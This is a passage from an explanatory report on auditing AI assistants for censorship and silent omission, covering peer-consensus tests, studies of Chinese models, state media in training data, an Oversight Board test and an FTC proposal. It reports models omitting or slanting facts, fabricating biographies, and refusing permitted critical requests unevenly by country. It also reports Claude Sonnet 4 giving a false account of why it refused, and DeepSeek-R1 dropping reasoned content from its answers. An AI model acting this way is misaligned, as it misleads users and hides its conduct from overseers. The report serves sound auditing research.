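With 14 valid answers, 80% is 11.2, so the researchers expect a fact only if at least 12 answers mention it. They can therefore detect its omission by at most two models. If three models leave it out, only 11 of the 14 answers (79%) mention it, and the researchers record no omission.

The panel had three Chinese models, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan. If all three give valid answers that leave out the same fact, the study can never flag the omission, although a national censorship policy could easily produce that pattern. A refusal can make the omission detectable. If DeepSeek refuses to answer and the other two leave the fact out, 11 of the 13 valid answers (85%) mention it, and the study flags both omissions.

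The test is even less sensitive in Chinese, which only nine of the models supported. Seven of nine is 78%, which is below the threshold, so eight must mention the fact before the test can flag the one remaining model for omitting it.

Lowering the threshold to 60% would catch omissions shared by up to five of the 14 models, but it would also count more ordinary differences of emphasis as omissions. An auditor interested in Chinese censorship could instead check the three Chinese models against the facts that the 11 models from other countries agree on, which would catch an omission even if all three shared it. This would suit a test of Chinese models but not a general ranking of openness, because it assumes that the other 11 are right about what matters.

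Comparing models can't reveal a fact that all of them leave out, whatever threshold is used. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) presents four questions for which none of 32 models gave all the verified accounts. One was about a corrected vote tally and another about conflicting reports of a cause of death. These gaps may have nothing to do with censorship, but a comparison between models would miss them either way.

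### Refusals and omissions

Several models refused more often when asked in the language of their developer's country or about people born there. GigaChat, made by the Russian bank Sberbank, refused 33.5% of requests in Russian and 7.5% in English. Nearly all its refusals in Russian were stock messages, which suggests a separate filter. DeepSeek refused 5.8% of requests about people born in China and at most 1.3% for any other region. Gemini with its default safety filters refused most often about people born in the United States (8.0%) and least often about those born in China (0.9%).

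Wenxiaoyan refused no requests about people born in China. However, the panel agreed on a crime accusation for nine of these people, and Wenxiaoyan left out the accusation for three, more than any other model did. The panel also agreed in praising ten of these people for fighting crime, and Wenxiaoyan left out that praise for four.

Wenxiaoyan also omitted many accusations against people born outside China. It left out an agreed accusation for 28% of the relevant people born in Africa, 25.5% of those born in Asia outside China, and about 18% of all those born outside China. A model with that 18% rate would miss three or more of nine people about 21% of the time by chance. The crime results are therefore better evidence that Wenxiaoyan tends to omit accusations in general than that Baidu replaced refusals with omissions specifically for Chinese figures.

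Noels and colleagues found that models rarely had high rates of both refusal and omission. This is partly due to their method, in which a refused answer cannot count as an omission.

### Short answers

Noels and colleagues named Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT as the models that tended to omit the most. These three also wrote the shortest answers. The percentages below are for answers in English and combine the study's regional results for crimes. The lengths are average numbers of tokens (words or parts of words) across every language a model supported.

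| Model | Average length | Left out an agreed accusation | Left out agreed praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,011 | 10% | 12% |
| Wenxiaoyan | 1,052 | 18% | 22% |
| YandexGPT | 1,155 | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 1,687 | 10% | 9% |
| Gemini (filters off) | 1,758 | 9% | 14% |
| Grok | 2,748 | 6% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 2,884 | 8% | 8% |

Answer length alone could produce differences like these. Suppose two assistants choose at random from the same 20 facts about a politician. If one includes ten facts and the other includes 18, the first will omit any given fact half the time and the second only 10% of the time. The researchers acknowledged they had not controlled for length.

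Claude's high omission rate is therefore weak evidence of deliberate filtering. In the crime results, it left out accusations about as often as GPT-4o did, and Gemini left out praise more often. Wenxiaoyan's omissions are harder to explain by answer length, because its answers were slightly longer than Claude's but omitted accusations almost twice as often. The comparison is rough, since Claude's average covers six languages and Wenxiaoyan's covers only two.

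### Other weaknesses of peer consensus

The panel agreed on a crime accusation for only 9 of the 57 people born in China (16%), compared with 25% of those born elsewhere in Asia. With nine people, a single omission changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points. The nine are also a biased selection, because an accusation that all three Chinese models avoided would usually not have qualified. Grouping by birthplace is also a problem because it puts government leaders and their opponents in the same category.

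Half of the 14 models in this mostly Western panel were American, including two from Google and two from Meta. Models from the same company may share training data and policies, so their agreement on a fact is weaker evidence of its importance than agreement between unrelated models.

The results also depend on a single judge. Suppose all 14 answers mention an accusation, but the judge overlooks each mention 5% of the time. When the accusation still passes the 80% threshold, each model will appear to have omitted it about 4.5% of the time, although none did. Every model except Wenxiaoyan had a measured omission rate between 6% and 10% for crime accusations, so modest judging errors could account for much of what the study measured. Random variation adds uncertainty, because each model answered only once per person in each language.

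Using several judges reduces the first problem. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, treat opposing political topics, and found that the models' ranking stayed the same whichever leading model acted as judge. Judges can still share a bias, so people should also check a sample of the answers.

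### Checklists of expected facts

An auditor can avoid relying on agreement among the assistants by listing the important facts before looking at any answers. The auditor can then detect a fact that every assistant leaves out. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) gives evaluators a summary of each historical event based on scholarly consensus. An answer fails if it omits facts essential to understanding the event, but not if it omits minor details. *HealMed* (2026) similarly scores medical answers from 1 to 5 for completeness against an expert-verified reference. An answer can get full marks without including every detail in the reference.

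Whoever writes the list still has to decide what is essential. A useful rule from *Rubricon* (2026) is to include the facts, dates and qualifications that a question naturally calls for, but not material that would answer a different question. The list for "Who is this minister?" should probably include a conviction for taking bribes in office, but not the judge's name. Experts seem to notice such gaps. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), all ten specialists who assessed AI answers about research papers mentioned some form of incompleteness without being prompted.

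Casademunt and colleagues automatically built a much larger checklist, with more than 1,500 facts for 90 questions on subjects censored in China. They generated 20 answers to each question with GPT-4.1-mini, an American model, and kept facts that appeared in at least three of the answers and passed a check by a second model. The Chinese models had no influence on the list, but it would still lack anything GPT-4.1-mini consistently left out.

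Their scoring also distinguishes facts that an answer omits from facts that it contradicts. For example, an assistant that denies deaths at a protest, rather than just not mentioning them, gives users false information. The results cannot show how often Chinese models omit facts in general, because the researchers chose questions that a Qwen model had answered badly.

### Retrieved documents

For subjects without an expert list, an auditor can collect relevant documents and check which of their facts appear in the answer. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, define the score as

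S = covered facts / (covered facts + missing facts)

where only facts relevant to the question count. They tested three ways of finding the missing facts and checked 50 outputs from each by hand. The simplest, asking a language model to list the covered and missing facts directly, was fully correct for 88%. Turning the texts into questions and comparing the answers was fully correct for 66%, and matching individual statements for 48%.

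They then gave five open-weight models 500 questions from a Reddit forum, with three web documents for each, and told them to answer comprehensively. The best model covered 83% of the relevant facts by the direct method and 71% by the question method. The worst covered 73% and 66%. A model that leaves out a quarter of the facts about a protest may therefore be omitting no more than it usually does, so an auditor needs to score control topics in the same way for comparison.

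The documents must also be reliable. If one contains a false claim, the method penalises an answer for leaving that claim out. If they all come from a censored search engine, the reference will have the same gaps as the answers.

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) describes another way to check a summary against its source. The method changes one fact in the source, such as a death toll, and measures how much less likely the same summary becomes. If the change makes little difference, the summary probably does not report that fact. This could help when a summary hints at a fact without stating it, but it requires the source text and a model that can calculate those probabilities.

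### The same model on a matched topic

A model's answers on one topic can also be compared with its own answers on another. In *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), Finke and Casper asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and compared how each model treated stories about its own maker with how it treated the rest. The models included recent ones such as Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

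The calculation is similar to the one for the exposure gap. Suppose a company's models score 0.60 for favourable treatment of its own stories and 0.50 for stories about others, on a scale from 0 to 1. Other companies' models score 0.45 and 0.50 on the same two sets. The company's models are 0.10 more favourable to its own stories, while the others are 0.05 less favourable to them, so the gap is 0.15. Being equally brief or positive about all stories does not affect a model's gap.

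Finke and Casper found a gap of about 0.15 for xAI, the maker of Grok, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. They found no evidence of a gap for Alibaba, Meta or Google. The score weighted completeness, language and content equally, so the gap could reflect a kinder tone instead of missing facts. An audit of omissions should report completeness separately. For all four companies with a gap, the newest model was the least biased, which could mean that the models had improved or that they detected the test.

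The main difficulty is finding comparable topics. Phan and colleagues' study, for example, paired Christianity with Islam. GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write "a blanket attack on Islam", offering a shorter critique of particular laws and movements instead. This is unequal treatment, but someone could argue that the two requests carry different risks of encouraging hatred. Two government ministers convicted of similar crimes in different countries would be easier to compare.

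### Separating omission from brevity

Suppose three assistants describe a minister without mentioning a well-documented bribery conviction. The auditor asks each for a new answer of about 300 words and discards any that are much shorter or longer. The auditor then asks each assistant, "What legal cases has the minister faced?"

| Assistant | First answer | 300-word answer | Follow-up answer | Likely explanation |
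|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 words, no conviction | Mentions the conviction | Mentions the conviction | Brevity |
| B | 300 words, no conviction | No conviction | Mentions the conviction | Omission |
| C | 300 words, no conviction | No conviction | Reports no cases | Ignorance or stronger suppression |

Assistant B has the information but leaves it out unless asked. It may rank convictions below other facts, so the auditor should repeat the 300-word request for a comparable minister in another country. If B mentions the conviction in 3 of 20 answers about the first minister and 16 of 20 about the second, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

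The follow-up question should not name the conviction, because an assistant may agree with whatever the question suggests. A separate question about an invented charge would test for this, much as the invented "Tomorrow Revolution" did in the Beijing experiment.

Assistant C needs more work. Repeating the question, or reading any reasoning the model prints, may reveal whether it knows about the conviction.

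## Company policy or training data: political questions put to Chinese and American models

An auditor who finds that an assistant leaves out a fact still has to find out why. The company may have imposed a rule, for example by training the model to decline certain questions or by putting a filter in front of it. Or the model may have learned from text that rarely mentioned the fact or mostly gave one side's version of events. Users see the same answer either way, but the company can drop a rule, while filling a gap in the data requires different training text.

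Buyl and colleagues explain that outsiders struggle to separate the effects of company policy from those of training data because a developer's home region affects its choice of training data, the languages it supports and the moderation rules it follows. A simple comparison of Chinese and American models mixes these influences. Narrower comparisons can help, because moderation rules and training data would sometimes lead to different results.

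| Comparison | If a company rule is the cause | If the training data are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| One model in two languages | Little difference, unless the rule covers only one language | More suppression in the language with more censored or slanted text |
| Sensitive and harmless topics | Suppression of sensitive topics only | The same, if censors removed those topics from the web |
| Models released before and after a new law | A change soon after the law | Little or no sudden change |
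| One model before and after extra training on the suspect text | Answers need not change | Answers move towards the text |

### 145 questions about Chinese politics

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". They also prohibit content that harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release.

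*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested whether models from China withhold more political information than models from elsewhere. Jennifer Pan also worked on the studies of censored and fabricated posts on the Chinese internet. The paper compared four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) with five American ones (OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 2 and an "uncensored" version of Llama 2). Seven of the nine date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how today's models behave.

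The 145 questions came from Human Rights Watch reports on China, Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually, and events that censors had removed from social media. Each model answered every question in 100 separate conversations, with the questions in a new random order each time. That produced 14,500 responses per model in Chinese, and the same number in English for every model except Ernie Bot.

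Pan and Xu identified refusals by looking for typical phrases in responses of limited length, counted the characters in each response, and checked whether the response was "completely inaccurate", meaning that it lacked the key parts of the correct answer. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to say that she was a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her.

In Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8%. The 100 repetitions make each rate precise, but the nine models still come from only four Chinese developers and two American ones. If nationality made no difference, all four Chinese developers would still refuse more often than both American ones about 7% of the time (1 in 15). That calculation uses only the ranking, and the size of the gap makes chance a less likely explanation.

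The other two measures matter more for detecting quiet suppression, because they cover questions that a model appeared to answer. Chinese models gave shorter answers on average even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals, but length alone is weak evidence of suppression.

The accuracy results were less consistent than the refusal rates. DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM had rates of about 8%, within the American range. BaiChuan's figure may understate its inaccuracy, because a model that refuses has fewer chances to be wrong. If the 8% is a share of all its responses, about 21% of the answers it gave were completely inaccurate.

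This measure also misses partial omissions. An answer could pass if it called Gao Yu an arrested journalist but left out the reason for her arrest.

### Refutation, avoidance and fabrication

Pan and Xu sorted the completely inaccurate answers into three patterns. One is refutation, in which the answer contradicts the question's premise. When they asked a Chinese model about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, its answer was that no official information in China identified him as one, and that everyone should obey the law.

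Avoidance means responding on the subject but leaving out the main point. When asked about internet censorship, a Chinese model wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law", but didn't mention the Great Firewall or any other means of blocking information. Someone who knew nothing about the firewall could take this for a complete answer.

In fabrication, the model replaces the facts with invented ones. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

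These patterns offer clues about the cause, but none is conclusive. A model that had never read about Liu might well invent a career for him, so the fabrication alone could result from a gap in the training data. The reply about Wei is harder to explain that way, because it treats official recognition as the test of whether something is true. The model could have learned to do that from its developer's training or from official Chinese texts, and the same is true of the phrase about managing the internet.

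The clearest sign of a rule is a refusal to discuss a subject that nobody needed to censor. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall. Pan and Xu suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may have triggered the refusal. An overly broad filter would explain this more easily than a shortage of training text, since Mutianyu is a famous tourist site.

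### What the comparisons rule out

Pan and Xu considered whether the Chinese models might be less capable, or whether their makers might be catering to customers with different preferences. Either could lower the quality of answers on every subject, so they picked out 30 less sensitive questions among the 145, on topics that the Chinese government lets people discuss or publicises itself. The Chinese models refused these much less often, and the gap with the American models was much smaller. General weakness or caution therefore cannot explain most of the difference.

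The published comparison probably understates the effect of sensitivity, because it compares the 30 questions with the full list, which includes them. If DeepSeek refused 10% of the 30, its overall refusal rate of 36% would mean that it refused about 43% of the other 115.

However, this test can't separate a company rule from censored training data. Chinese censors have spent decades deleting posts about protests and dissidents, so models trained on what remains would have the least information about those subjects. The researchers also used their own judgement to choose the 30 questions, then searched Baidu to check that information was available. Baidu can restrict a search to approved sources, so a topic could pass that check while critical accounts of it remained hidden.

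Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, which is consistent with Chinese training text being part of the cause. But a model's country of origin affected its refusal rate much more than the language did. American models hardly ever refused when answering in Chinese, although they had also learned from censored Chinese text. Learning from some censored Chinese text is therefore not enough to produce refusal rates of 30% or more.

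Training data may still play a role. Chinese developers may use far more Chinese text than American developers do, and what a model learns in one language can affect its answers in another, so asking a question in English doesn't remove the influence of Chinese training data.

The evidence from timing comes from a single model. Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM based on a release from before the Measures took effect. It refused 10% of the questions, compared with 32% to 60% for the Chinese models released afterwards, and gave the longest answers of the four Chinese models. The American models changed little over the same period. This is consistent with the Measures having an effect, but ChatGLM also came out of academic research, which could explain its greater openness. A better test would compare versions from one developer released before and after the Measures took effect.

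Pan and Xu warn that their study does not show that regulation caused the censorship. They can show that other explanations don't account for the whole difference, but not how much each one contributes. They also sent their questions through the developer interface instead of the public apps. In manual tests, some services ended and deleted whole conversations, which the main study doesn't cover.

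Rules and training data aren't entirely separate in China, because the Measures also require companies to use lawful data. China's internet regulator reported that during a 2025 campaign BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources", while other companies improved their filters for political content. A model might therefore know nothing about a protest because its developer followed an order to leave out the sources that described it, and from the answers alone this would look like an accidental gap.

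### State-controlled news in the training text

Researchers can test the effect of state-controlled news by adding it to an American model, which is easier than removing the effects of censorship from a finished Chinese one. Waight, Yang, Margaret Roberts and colleagues did this in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, in one of six linked studies that *Nature* published in 2026.

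The researchers first checked whether news scripted or curated by the Chinese state appears in training text. Most companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers used CulturaX, a large public dataset built partly from copies of ordinary web pages. They compared its Chinese documents with two collections of such news, looking for shared runs of five words.

Comparing five-word runs can detect lightly edited copies. A 100-word article contains 96 five-word runs, and changing one word affects at most five, which leaves at least 91 intact. Two articles written independently would seldom share many. The method misses paraphrases, including state messages that people have put into their own words.

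About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, matched state-coordinated news. That made such news about 41 times as common as entries from Chinese Wikipedia, according to *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), an article from Princeton's school of public affairs. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, as many as 24% matched. The average across all subjects therefore greatly understates the share of state-coordinated news in the political text used to train a model.

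To test whether commercial models had been trained on the same material, the researchers gave them the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as high a rate as for phrases from general web text. This is good evidence that the phrases were in the training data, though it doesn't show that they affected the opinions the models express.

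To test whether state-coordinated news in training data changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues continued training Llama 2, whose parameters anyone can download, on such news. They then compared its answers about Chinese politics with those of the original model. If the added news had no effect, each version would give the more pro-government answer about half the time. After as few as 6,400 documents, the retrained version did so nearly 80% of the time in Chinese. Training on other Chinese text had a smaller effect, so additional Chinese text alone doesn't explain the result.

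No one had told the model to praise or avoid anything, so the experiment shows that training text alone can slant a model's answers. Pan and Xu's comparisons could not show this. The experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial product. Its 6,400 documents were concentrated at the end of training, while a company's model is trained on state media mixed with a vast amount of other text. The developer then trains the model further to behave as an assistant, which could weaken or strengthen the slant.

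The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to Chinese. This supports the objection that asking a Chinese model questions in English doesn't isolate it from its Chinese training data.

### The same model in different languages

If state media influenced commercial models in this way, the models should describe China's leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. Nine people compared pairs of answers without knowing which language each was from, and rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. The same pattern appeared with real questions from users, and with questions about Russia and North Korea in those countries' languages.

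This comparison is useful because both sides have the same developer. Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, notes that one of the tests used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. An American company had no obvious reason to write a rule favouring the Chinese government only in Chinese, so the training data is a more plausible cause. The team has since repeated the main tests with current models, and the pattern largely held.

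The final study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. This restriction let the researchers link each language to one government, but it excluded widely shared languages such as Spanish. For each country, they measured how much more favourably models described its government in the local language than in English. For countries with little press freedom, the local-language answers were noticeably more favourable. For countries with a free press, the answers differed little between languages, and for some the local-language answers were slightly less favourable.

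Subtracting the English answers removes a model's general opinion of each government, but not every difference between countries. Where the press is not free, people may also be afraid to criticise the government online, or may think better of it. Either would make the local web more favourable to the government, even without state media. The researchers describe this result as a correlation and rely on the Llama experiment to show how state media could produce it.

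All of these tests measured how favourable an answer was, not what it left out. An answer could mention a crackdown and still praise the government. To detect omissions, an auditor could keep the design but replace the favourability rating with a list of expected facts, then check whether the same model mentioned fewer of them in the local language.

### Flooding before the model exists

State media dilute other sources in training data much as human commenters diluted discussion on Chinese social media with government posts, but the dilution happens before anyone asks the model a question. Newspapers, apps and ordinary websites reprint the same official wording, and a developer who gathers text indiscriminately collects the copies too, so the training data will contain more of whatever a government publishes most.

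Deletion strengthens the effect even if the government publishes nothing more. Suppose a dataset contains 100 documents about a leader, 24 of which repeat state media. If censors had deleted half of the other 76 before the collection began, only 62 documents would remain, and state media would account for 39% of them, up from 24%.

None of this requires the developer's cooperation or knowledge. Brandon Stewart, a co-author, told Princeton SPIA that such efforts can influence models "sometimes unintentionally". Hendrix reports that the researchers think the slant comes from how companies train models, not from a direct attempt to manipulate them. They worry that governments may now start trying to manipulate models deliberately.

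Readers are also less able to discount the source, because language models, as Stewart puts it, "separate the message from the messenger". Someone who reads a state newspaper can see who published it, but an assistant gives the same claims in its own neutral tone.

### Ten models and a protest flyer

Another kind of test changes only the country in the request. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, used this approach to compare ten models from six companies. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Board asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about four targets in each of ten places: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government in general.

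Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five places, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States, have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board sent every request five times in March 2026, in English and from an Australian internet address. It also asked for opinions and for material about violence, and collected 13,524 responses in total.

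On average, the models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive governments and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The rates varied widely between models, as those for eight of the ten show.

| Model | Company | Permissive governments | Restrictive governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% |
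| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% |

Most of these were open refusals, so they don't count as quiet suppression. The Board also counted a few less obvious responses that dodged the task, such as a limerick that contained no criticism. Even users who got an open refusal couldn't see that it depended on the country. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping, once explaining that it couldn't criticise him "or any other political leader". It wrote all five flyers about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III, so this explanation was wrong. The Board warns that a model's explanations of its own behaviour are unreliable.

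The results also show that comparing assistants with one another can miss unusual refusal patterns. Llama 4 Maverick's 30% refusal rate for restrictive governments is close to the average of 34%, and it stands out only when compared with the model's own 0% rate for permissive ones. The consensus method can miss shared omissions in the same way, so an auditor should also compare each model with itself on a matched topic.

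The responses cover only ten places, so the evidence is weaker than their number suggests. The restrictive places had five of the six highest refusal rates; the exception was Taiwan, in fifth place. If the laws made no difference, a ranking at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 0.8% of the time. But the Board picked the places deliberately, and they differ in more than their laws. For example, protesting is more dangerous in Saudi Arabia than in Chile, and a model may respond to that danger rather than to any rule about criticism.

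Taiwan is the most informative exception. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive places, while Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% and 47.5%. The Board's table of Taiwan results conflicts with its text for the Google, DeepSeek and OpenAI models, so those figures are less reliable. Taiwan protects political speech, so its laws can't explain the difference. The models may have learned to treat Taiwan as sensitive because of its dispute with China, either from their training text or from their developers' safety training.

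The models' opinions are evidence against a simple pro-government slant. When they answered, they recommended supporting permissive governments more often than restrictive ones, and they cited human rights as a reason not to support the restrictive ones. They were also less likely to recommend protesting against restrictive governments, but usually because of the danger to the protester. A model trained heavily on state media would probably praise these governments, so this pattern looks more like excessive caution. However, the Board asked only in English, and Waight and colleagues found that answers in English were less favourable.

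The models refused more often for restrictive countries only on some kinds of request. In both groups of countries, they declined 41% of requests for opinions and over 90% of requests for material about violence. Anthropic has publicly said that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, which may explain why its models often decline to give opinions, but doesn't explain why a model will write a critical flyer about one leader and not another.

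The Board says it can't determine the cause. It used few prompts, in only one language, and tested particular versions of each model. It also switched off the cloud services' optional safety filters. This helps isolate the models themselves, but the public apps may behave differently. The Board wants companies to disclose government requests that affect a model's output, and to tell users when a legal restriction has shaped an answer.

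### The US proposal on hidden distortion

In the United States, the distinction between a rule and a flaw in the data may have legal consequences. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The statement would treat some hidden distortions of AI answers as deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices.

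According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC believes that AI companies explicitly or implicitly tell customers that their systems try to give accurate answers. A company that deliberately steers answers towards an undisclosed goal may therefore be deceiving its customers. Errors caused by technical limits would not count as deception unless the company misrepresented how often they happen.

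A company could avoid liability by telling users about its goal. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that a line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough, and that the further the system departed from what users expect, the more prominent the notice would have to be.

The proposal also has a political purpose, which is to carry out an order by President Trump that targets state AI laws, especially Colorado's law against discrimination by automated systems. *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (Rozen and Godoy, 2026) reports that, in the FTC's view, training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory responses could itself break the law. The FTC's theory could also apply to a company that secretly made its assistant avoid discussing a scandal, since Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State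 AI Laws* notes that the FTC lists public pressure over politically sensitive answers among the possible motives for steering.

Both commissioners voted to seek comments, and the comment period closed on 31 July. The Federal Register still listed the document as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since. A final statement would tell companies how the FTC intends to apply existing law, without creating a new one.

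If the theory covers only deliberate steering, intent is the hardest thing to prove. Neither Pan and Xu, with 14,500 responses per model, nor the Oversight Board could establish it. A company accused of hiding a subject could reply that its model had learned the gap from the web, and the Llama experiment shows that this defence can be plausible. The FTC has an advantage over outside researchers because it can demand internal documents.

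Critics also question what the FTC means by accuracy. Arnold & Porter expects companies to object that the proposal doesn't clearly define "accuracy" or other terms such as "objectivity". Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, an industry group that submitted comments, argues that a model's output reflects both its training data and its designers' choices. If so, a model has no untouched answer for a company to distort. For example, a developer might find that its model praises a government more in that country's language than in English, and retrain it to remove the difference. That would deliberately steer the model away from what it had learned, but might well make its answers more accurate.

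Moriarty (2026), who advised the FTC's previous chair, points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the proposal covers what companies claim about their models, not what the models write. A company could openly sell a chatbot with strong political views. The FTC would therefore have to show that a company had promised neutrality, in words or by implication. In an earlier case, *International Harvester*, the FTC declined to treat a company's mere silence about its product as deception, because that would have expanded the idea of deception "virtually without limits".

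## Comparing DeepSeek's reasoning with its answers

Some services let users read a reasoning model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Auditors can then compare that reasoning with the answer. If DeepSeek-R1 or another reasoning model writes about a subject in its reasoning but leaves it out of its answer, ignorance is unlikely to explain the omission.

### The relevance score

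In February and March 2025, Qiu and colleagues asked R1 in Chinese to comment on each of their 646 censored topics as a "social issue in China". They used DeepSeek's developer interface instead of its public app. The censored topics included 286 specific events and 360 general issues. The 20 baseline topics, 10 of each type, included the death of Queen Elizabeth II, global warming and internet censorship in Iran.

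Software divided each topic into words and checked which of them appeared in the reasoning and in the answer. The relevance score is

relevance = (topic words in the answer / topic words in the reasoning) × 100

Suppose the topic is "factory workers' unpaid wages" and the reasoning contains all four words. An answer that mentions only "workers" and "wages" scores 2/4 × 100, or 50. An answer about the country's economic progress that contains none of the four scores zero.

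The 12 hard refusals were four error messages reading "Content Exists Risk" and eight blanks. The 72 topics whose answers contained none of the topic's words scored zero. The paper describes these as 11.1% of non-empty replies, but 72 is 11.1% of all 646 topics and 11.4% of the 634 that received a reply. The paper also in one place counts 637 non-empty replies, which doesn't match its count of 12 refusals. These discrepancies are too small to affect the findings.

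Zero scores were significantly more common for events than for general issues. Censorship of either kind was most frequent for topics about legal institutions, politics and history. According to Qiu and colleagues, the zero scores mostly involved criticism of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action. King, Pan and Roberts found that social media censors also deleted posts related to collective action, but generally left criticism alone.

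None of the 20 baseline topics scored zero, but this is weak evidence on its own, because a sample that small would contain no zeros about 9% of the time even if baseline topics had the same 11.4% rate of zeros. The full range of scores provides better evidence. Qiu and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Baseline topics scored higher than sensitive ones for events (p = 0.001) and for general issues (p = 0.029).

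### What a score of zero can mean

A written refusal that doesn't name the topic also scores zero, so the 72 cases may include some that users would recognise as refusals. Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks as hard refusals. Pan and Xu searched for typical refusal phrases and found that DeepSeek refused 36% of their questions in Chinese. The two studies used different questions, but their different definitions of refusal could account for much of the gap. An auditor looking for quiet suppression would need to read the 72 answers and set the refusals aside.

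The score is also weak evidence of what information the model had. Reasoning often begins by restating the request, so the topic's words can appear there even if the model has no facts about the topic. A model that wrote "the user is asking about unpaid wages at a factory" and then changed the subject would score zero, whether or not it had information about a particular dispute. To show that the model withheld information, an auditor has to find a fact in the reasoning that was not in the question.

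The score can be too low or too high. An answer loses points for saying "staff" instead of "workers", while one that repeats every word of the topic scores 100 even if it leaves out that police arrested the workers. Short topics are especially likely to cause false alarms, because a one-word topic such as "VPN" can score only 0 or 100 once the reasoning has mentioned it.

Another problem is that the baseline requests left out the words "in China", so the two sets differed in wording as well as sensitivity. The model may be more guarded whenever someone asks about a social problem in China. The 37 topics about technology, science, the environment and rural life provide a partial check, because they had the same "in China" wording and none scored zero. Mentioning China was evidently not enough to push an answer off the subject. Harmless Chinese topics, such as high-speed rail or a popular cooking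 show, would still have been a better baseline.

### Rebuilding the expected answer

Qiu and colleagues' second test tries to reconstruct the answer that the reasoning should have produced.

1. They saved the full reasoning R1 wrote for each topic.
2. They gave that text, unchanged, as a prompt to DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's models.
3. They treated V3's reply as the "expected" answer and compared its words with those in R1's actual answer.

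They scored the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. No pair scored below 0.40 for the baseline topics, technology or history, while every other group had at least one pair below that level. Three groups scored significantly lower than the baseline: Covid and public health, social issues and rights, and the environment and rural issues.

They also counted the topics in which each word appeared more often in one answer than in the other. The table gives some of the largest differences.

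| Word | Type of topic | Topics where the expected answer used it more | Topics where the actual answer used it more |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | General issues | 220 | 84 |
| Government | General issues | 77 | 29 |
| Law | Events | 56 | 22 |
| Media | Events | 25 | 6 |
| Oversight | Events | 18 | 5 |
| Innovation | General issues | 17 | 49 |
| Enhance | General issues | 23 | 55 |

The word "transparency" appeared only in the expected answer for 52 events, and "fact" did so for 58. Qiu and colleagues conclude that R1 removes language about accountability and sometimes adds propaganda. They note that "innovation", "enhance", "influence" and "face" (as in facing a problem) are among the 500 most frequent words in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

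The evidence for propaganda is weak. Many of a newspaper's 500 most frequent words are common in Chinese writing generally, so the comparison also needs a sample of ordinary Chinese text. In addition, the word "influence" appeared more often in R1's answers than in its reasoning for general issues, but less often for events. A consistent preference for official language would not obviously produce that difference.

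### Why V3 is a poor reference

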